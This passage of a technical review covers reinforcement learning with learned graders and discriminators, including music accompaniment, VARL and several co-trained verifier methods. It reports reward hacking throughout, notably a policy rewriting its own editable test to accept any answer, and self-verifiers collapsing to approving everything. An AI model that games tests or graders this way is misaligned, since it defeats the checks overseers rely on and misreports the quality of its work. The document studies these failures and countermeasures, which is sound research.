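| New method without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| New method with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Across three training runs, diversity on the test songs averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. Harmony on those songs also improved, but by only slightly more than it varied between runs. With GRPO as the training algorithm, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

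The diversity score has two weaknesses. It relies on a chord encoder from one of the reward models, so it isn't fully independent of training. It also compares accompaniments across the whole test set, so a policy could score well while always playing the same chords to a given melody.

In a simulation where a second model improvised the melody, the discriminator raised diversity from 5.7 to 12.9 and harmony from 0.540 to 0.648. The model without reinforcement learning scored higher on both, at 18.1 and 0.650. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the melody model, which had learned to accommodate its partner, so the partner had little need to adapt.

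Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. With each system they played a fixed melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. On average, they rated the new method highest for how well it matched their melody, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. Its leads over ReaLchords in adaptation speed and control were statistically significant. In these sessions its diversity was 11.8, compared with 9.8 for ReaLchords, and harmony was almost the same.

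The ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator. ReaLchords also trained on fewer songs and lacked the new method's bonus for randomness, and the musicians didn't try the new method without its discriminator. The simulations with fixed melodies compare the new method with and without the discriminator, but they can't show what players would have felt.

Further experiments show that the result depends on the other rewards. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456 and didn't raise diversity. Without any rule-based penalties, the policy produced invalid chord sequences, so the discriminator alone didn't prevent reward hacking. A discriminator that saw the melody as well as the chords was less effective, with a diversity of 23.5. Wu and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular training pairs.

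They also conclude that a KL penalty wasn't enough to prevent the collapse, but their penalty had a strength of only 0.001. At that strength, a score difference of 0.01 changes the optimal probability ratio between two outputs by a factor of about 22,000. A stronger penalty might therefore have preserved more variety, though probably with less harmony.

### Mode collapse and overoptimisation

Wu and colleagues describe the repeated chords as reward hacking, but losing diversity and hacking a grader aren't always the same problem. In an online discussion, one participant presented the difficulties of GANs and the overoptimisation of reward models as examples of one danger, training a model against a learned supervisor. A researcher who worked on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replied that GAN mode collapse seemed largely unrelated to overoptimisation. The reward models in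 the paper's 2022 experiments had learned only from the original policy's outputs, whereas a GAN's discriminator constantly receives new data. The researcher expected repeated retraining of the reward model to reduce overoptimisation.

The example with three kinds of output supports the distinction. If the scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 are perfectly accurate, training with $\beta=0.05$ removes most of the variety but raises average true quality from 0.80 to 0.99. Conversely, a policy could fool a grader with a dozen different exploits and remain quite varied.

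The two problems coincide when variety is part of true quality and the grader ignores it, as in the music experiments. Judging outputs one at a time can't reveal a lack of variety, even if every judgement is perfect. In a frozen-grader test, developers who care about variety should therefore ask people to rate sets of outputs, including several answers to the same prompt.

### The need for human examples

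A discriminator needs human examples to restore human variety, and it ties the policy to whatever those examples contain. Wu and colleagues used pop and folk songs, so their discriminator would probably give an unusual jazz harmony a low score even if it suited the melody. More variety also isn't always better. Before reinforcement learning, their model's output was more varied than the real songs, largely because the model often played chords that didn't fit.

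Many collections of human writing also contain only one answer to each prompt, so they show how answers vary from prompt to prompt but not how many good answers a single prompt has. A teacher model can easily supply several answers to each prompt, but the policy then learns to match the teacher's variety, which the teacher's own reinforcement learning may already have reduced.

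## Keeping the grader's signal informative

A discriminator can steer a policy towards human work only while its scores separate the policy's better outputs from its worse ones. The scores may fail to do this if the discriminator recognises everything the policy writes with near certainty, or if the policy matches the human examples so well that the discriminator does no better than chance. GAN researchers try to avoid the first case and aim for the second, but developers who want to reuse their grader have to avoid both.

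### When the discriminator becomes too accurate

A discriminator computes a raw number $a$, called the logit, and converts it to a probability $D=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The generator in the original GAN minimises $\log(1-D)$, whose slope in the logit is

$$\frac{d}{da}\log(1-D)=-D$$

The slope has size 0.5 at $D=0.5$, where the discriminator rates an image as equally likely to be real or fake, but only 0.002 at $D=0.002$. The generator therefore learns least when its images are easiest to recognise as fake.

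Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explain why this happens so often in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generator usually turns a short list of random numbers into an image with many more pixels, so its images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images. Real images also appear to lie on a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never line up exactly, even over a small region, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly, and its output is flat around almost every image. If the actual discriminator's outputs and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect discriminator's, the generator's gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ limits how strongly the images respond to the generator's weights. Training the discriminator for longer reduces $\epsilon$, which shrinks the gradient.

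To check this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a GAN for up to 25 passes through its data, by which time the images looked very good. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its error quickly fell towards zero, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates.

Goodfellow and colleagues recommended the alternative objective $-\log D$, whose slope has size $1-D$, which is 0.998 when $D=0.002$. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) notes that this objective eases the vanishing-gradient problem but makes training less stable and more prone to oscillate.

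### What changes with policy gradients

A language-model policy learns from scores instead of the discriminator's slope, and many training algorithms rescale those scores within a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers get scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.002. Their mean is 0.002 and their standard deviation is about 0.0007. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages, the numbers that determine how training changes each answer's probability:

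| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.002 | −1.4, 0, 1.4, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.4, 0, 1.4, 0 |
| 0.499, 0.500, 0.501, 0.500 | −1.4, 0, 1.4, 0 |
| 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The size of the scores no longer matters, so the policy can still learn from a very confident discriminator if the discriminator ranks the answers correctly. But the algorithm enlarges a difference of 0.001 to full size even if the difference is only noise. If the noise in the scores has three times the standard deviation of the real differences in quality, the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.32, but the advantages are just as large. Developers therefore can't tell from the size of the updates whether the policy is learning anything useful. They can check by labelling several answers to the same prompt and comparing the grader's ranking with the labels.

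Tied scores give no signal, and rounding can create ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so scores of 0.9985 and 0.9995 both become 1. The spacing is much finer near 0.002. Using the logit as the reward avoids these ties near 1 unless the logit is extremely large.

Some developers subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The first row's advantages are then −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0, so the size of the score differences matters again. Small differences also have less influence relative to a KL penalty. With $\beta=0.001$, a difference of 0.001 multiplies the optimal odds between two answers by only 2.7.

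### VARL's reward and safeguards

The method of Damani and colleagues, called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), shows how these choices fit together in a complete training run. Its reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the test}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability and $\phi$ extracts the features of the answer that the discriminator sees. An answer that fails the test earns nothing, however human it looks.

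The expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average of $D$ over passing answers. With an optimal discriminator, that average is highest, at ½, when the policy's answers have the same distribution of features as the human answers. The log-odds, $\log[D/(1-D)]$, are a common alternative to $D$, but their average is never positive with an optimal discriminator. If passing answers averaged −1, raising the pass rate from 50% to 60% would lower the expected reward from −0.5 to −0.6, so the policy would do better by failing. Using $D$ also keeps every reward between 0 and 1, which limits the noise in the policy's updates.

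The researchers took several measures to stop the discriminator from becoming too accurate or forgetting what it had learned. They trained it alone for the first 20 steps, so that its scores were informative before the policy started learning from them. After that, they updated it only when its accuracy on the policy's latest answers was below 80%. The music system also skipped some discriminator updates, but it decided when to skip them based on the policy's reward instead of the discriminator's accuracy.

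The discriminator was trained on equal numbers of human and model answers, with only model answers that passed the test included. Otherwise it could have learned to recognise obvious failures, which already earn no reward. Half of the model answers were recent, and half were sampled at random from all earlier passing answers, because replaying old answers damps cycling.

Damani and colleagues didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and this may matter more than it seems. Suppose only one of eight answers passes the test, and the discriminator gives it 0.002 because it is plainly a hack. Its advantage is 0.00175 without the division but $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65, with it, the same as if the discriminator had given it 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the effect of the discriminator's low score whenever every other answer in the group fails. The researchers didn't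 test this, but developers who copy the reward should also leave out the division.

### Results on three tasks

The three experiments used different starting models and showed the discriminator different features:

| Task | Starting model | Training examples | What the discriminator saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Python programs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22,000 | The problem, the faulty program and the fix |
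| Writing stories | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25,000 | A short description of each story |
| Arithmetic with editable tests | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15,000 | The two files that the model returned |

In program repair, VARL's accuracy gain depended on the test. Training on the discriminator's score alone kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy, so the discriminator had learned what a human fix looks like but not whether it works.

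In one example, a faulty program had a wrong operator and tried to use the result of a Python command that sorts a list but returns nothing. A model trained only to imitate human fixes corrected the operator but left the sorting mistake. The policy trained on test results alone rewrote the program and still got it wrong. VARL's policy fixed the program by correcting the operator and moving the sorting to its own line.

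No test can establish the quality of a story, so during training a language model judged whether the policy's story was better than a human one. A different, stronger model judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety.

The researchers measured variety by having a model label 200 stories from each method on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. They calculated how evenly the stories spread over the possible labels and how much the label proportions differed from those of human stories. Training on verdicts alone came last on both measures. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. VARL stayed much closer to the human proportions.

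The comparison somewhat favours VARL, because its discriminator read descriptions that also covered tone, descriptive richness and originality, which are among the 15 features. It shows that a policy can match the features developers choose, but gives less evidence about features they leave out.

### The task with editable tests

The third task asks the model to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but the reward comes from running the returned test, so the model can earn full reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. The demonstrations came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them contained this hack.

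VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with a hacking rate of about 1%. Policies trained on the test alone hacked more than 96% of the time at KL penalty strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues suggest that a hacked answer can reuse so much ordinary text that it incurs little penalty. But these penalties were also weak. Even at 0.01, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the optimal odds by $e^{100}$, so a stronger penalty might still prevent hacking.

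VARL multiplies the test result by the discriminator's score. When the researchers added them here instead, a hacked answer still earned at least 1 for passing, and performance was much worse. In program repair, where the two signals conflict less, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

The researchers think the brief rise in hacking near step 30 ended because hacked answers became common enough for the discriminator to recognise them as the policy's. This fits the formula for an optimal discriminator, which gives a hacked answer a score of $0.1/(0.1+h)$ when hacks make up a share $h$ of the policy's passing answers, or about 0.17 at $h=0.5$.

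The same formula, however, predicts more hacking than the researchers found. At $h=0.01$ a hacked answer would score 0.91, because hacks would be rarer in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations. Suppose a hacked answer always passes and an honest attempt passes 60% of the time. The policy has no reason to change its mixture when both earn the same on average:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+h}=0.6\cdot\frac{0.9}{0.9+(1-h)}$$

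This gives $h\approx0.21$, so about a fifth of the passing answers would be hacks. The actual share was under 2%. Replay is one possible reason, because it kept the hacked answers from around step 30 in the discriminator's training data as examples of the policy's work. The discriminator also stopped updating when its accuracy was high enough, so it may never have reached the optimum.

The run may also have been too short to reach a resting point. It lasted only about 120 steps, with 128 prompts per step and a single pass through the data. A longer run, or one with more hacks among the demonstrations, could end with more hacking. Developers who use this method should therefore remove hacked demonstrations where they can.

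### Choosing what the discriminator sees

Giving the discriminator story descriptions instead of full stories also reduced the swings in story length. When it read full stories, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy earned less reward from the judge. A description of at most three sentences on each of five aspects removes most of the information about length, so the discriminator has to find other differences.

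What developers show the discriminator determines what the policy learns to imitate. A discriminator that is shown too much can rely on an easy clue such as length or formatting, but if it is shown too little, the policy can depart from human work in ways it can't detect. In the arithmetic task, for instance, the discriminator received the returned files but not the reasoning, so it gave the policy no incentive to make its reasoning look human.

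Damani and colleagues say that engineering reduced training instability but did not eliminate it. They don't test the safeguards separately, so we can't tell which a new run needs most.

### A discriminator with nothing left to detect

If a run like this succeeded completely, the discriminator would give ½ to everything that the humans or the policy write, as it does at a GAN's ideal end point, and its scores would be uninformative. For example, if 90% of the human programmers' fixes work and 90% of the policy's do too, broken fixes are equally common in both collections, so the discriminator gives a broken fix the same score as a working one. The objective doesn't determine the discriminator's score for text that neither the humans nor the policy would write, so its scores for a different policy could be arbitrary.

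Dividing by the standard deviation is risky at this point because the real differences between scores have disappeared and only small discriminator errors remain. The division scales these errors up into full-sized advantages, as in the row of scores near 0.5, and the resulting updates can push the policy away from the solution it has just reached. Stopping training there or reducing the learning rate avoids this.

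An earlier version of the discriminator isn't a good substitute, because it can detect the faults of the policy it trained against, but a new policy may have others. If developers want to keep using a grader, they need to train it on a target that doesn't disappear as the policy improves.

### Graders that learn from correct answers

Labels provide such a target, because a wrong answer is still wrong when the policy gives it as often as humans do. A program can supply the labels instead of people if it can check the answers.

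*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on mathematics together with a grader that reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's solution. A rule-based checker also extracted the final answer from each solution and compared it with the reference. The checker accepted only 63% of the correct solutions, mostly because the others were formatted unusually, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. *Cooper* therefore used the accepted solutions as positive examples for training the grader.

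For negative examples, another model rewrote each accepted solution to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirmed that the new version no longer matched. This gives the grader wrong answers to learn from even if the policy makes few mistakes. The check is not fully reliable, since 28% of the solutions that the checker rejected in a separate test were correct. The rewritten solutions may also contain different mistakes from those the policy makes.

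With the grader frozen, average accuracy on five sets of problems fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. The collapse began near step 120, as the reward jumped to almost 1. When the grader kept learning, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.0%. Accuracy reached 57.5% when training used the rule-based checker alone, so updating the grader helped mainly by preventing the collapse.

The grader's accuracy on a fixed benchmark was about 89% at the start and stayed near 89.7% throughout co-training. The frozen and updated graders were therefore almost equally accurate on this benchmark, although only one led to a collapse. A standard benchmark doesn't contain the outputs that a policy finds by optimising against the grader, so a good benchmark score can't replace a frozen-grader test.

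### Graders that look for mistakes

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the grader's work between a critic and an external validator. The critic reads an answer and names one likely flaw, such as a false statement or an input on which a program would fail. The validator then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic can't lower the policy's score merely by objecting, because the validator must confirm the flaw.

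In a programming task, the share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. Some decline is natural when a policy improves and makes fewer errors, but with an updated critic the share stayed above 39%, even though the policy ended up better.

In another task, a policy wrote short biographies, and the validator checked their facts against Wikipedia. With a frozen critic, 82.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 81.7% with an updated critic. But the policy trained with the frozen critic reached the higher percentage by stating fewer facts. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the updated critic, so developers who looked only at the percentage would have chosen the wrong run.

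Updating a grader on bad labels doesn't help. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the grader kept changing, but the policy's accuracy fell slightly, from 61.9% of facts correct before training to 60.7% at the end.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, used no outside labels. One model both solved mathematics problems and verified the answers. If at least 60% of its sampled solutions agreed on an answer, that answer served as the label for training the verifier. If fewer than 40% agreed, the verifier helped choose the label. This works only if answers with broad agreement are usually right, because the method cannot correct a mistake that most of the samples share.

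The following table compares frozen and updated graders in these three studies:

| Task and measure | Before training | Grader frozen | Grader updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | 54.9% | 38.9% | 58.0% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% |
| Programming, share of problems solved | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.3% |
| Biographies, correct facts in each | 19.6 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
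| AIME 2025, success on one attempt | 7.8% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025, success within 16 attempts | 31.6% | 28.8% | 47.0% |

Updating the grader improved the result in every row, but the gain ranged from about one percentage point to nearly twenty. In the programming task, an external validator backed up even the frozen critic, which limited how much the policy could gain by deception. The frozen grader in the mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5 and Llama had no such check.

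### When one model is both policy and grader

Sharing weights between the policy and grader saves memory, but training can then raise the reward by changing how the model judges. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two forms of this problem in a model trained both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Unit tests determined the reward for writing, and the reward for comparing depended on how close the model's scores were to the test results.

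Singh and colleagues describe a "safe bet collapse", in which the verifier gave every program a score of 0.5. If the reward is 1 minus the error, this score always earns 0.5, which is also what a guess of 0 or 1 earns on average when half the programs are correct. A verifier that can't yet tell the programs apart therefore gains nothing on average by guessing 0 or 1. Singh and colleagues changed the rule so that a score earns something only if it is within 0.2 of the truth, which is either 0 or 1. A score of 0.5 now earns nothing, while a guess of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average.

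Under the new rule, a verifier's scores no longer work as probabilities. If the verifier puts the chance that a program is correct at 70%, it earns 0.7 on average by scoring the program 1 and nothing by scoring it 0.7, so it learns to exaggerate. Developers who need probabilities, for instance to reward a policy that moves first, should use a different rule.

The other failure was the "empty solution loop". When the verifier trained on pairs of wrong programs, the model could drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong ones, which are easy to judge, even though they earned no reward from the unit tests. The researchers stopped this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

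That remedy makes correct programs more common in the verifier's training data than in the policy's output. If 80% of the policy's programs are correct and the pairs are random, correct programs make up 83% of the remaining data. A verifier that accepts everything would be right 83% of the time, so developers should track both its overall accuracy and how often it accepts incorrect programs.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that became too generous in this way. The model follows detailed instructions, then judges whether its answer satisfies each item on a checklist. The reward rises with the number of items it approves. Suppose an answer satisfies 70% of the items, and the verifier approves all of those and a fifth of the rest, for a score of 0.76. The model can raise the score to 1 by satisfying every item, or by approving every item whether or not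 the answer satisfies it, and training on the reward alone doesn't favour the first.

Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The researchers call this "always-yes collapse". They countered it by training the verifier on examples with known labels and on the policy's own recent answers. For the recent answers, they used the verifier's repeated judgements as labels when those judgements agreed strongly enough. They also penalised approvals in answers that had failed overall. With all these measures and eight judgements per item, accuracy reached 77.0%. But that run lasted only 100 steps, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards would have prevented collapse over 400 steps.

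Freezing the starting model as the verifier avoided the collapse but did not improve accuracy, which was 73.8% after 200 steps. Much larger frozen verifiers worked best. Accuracy reached 84.2% after 500 steps with a 20-billion-parameter verifier and 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. So for a run of a few hundred steps on requirements that are easy to state separately, a strong frozen grader can be better than a weak one that keeps learning.
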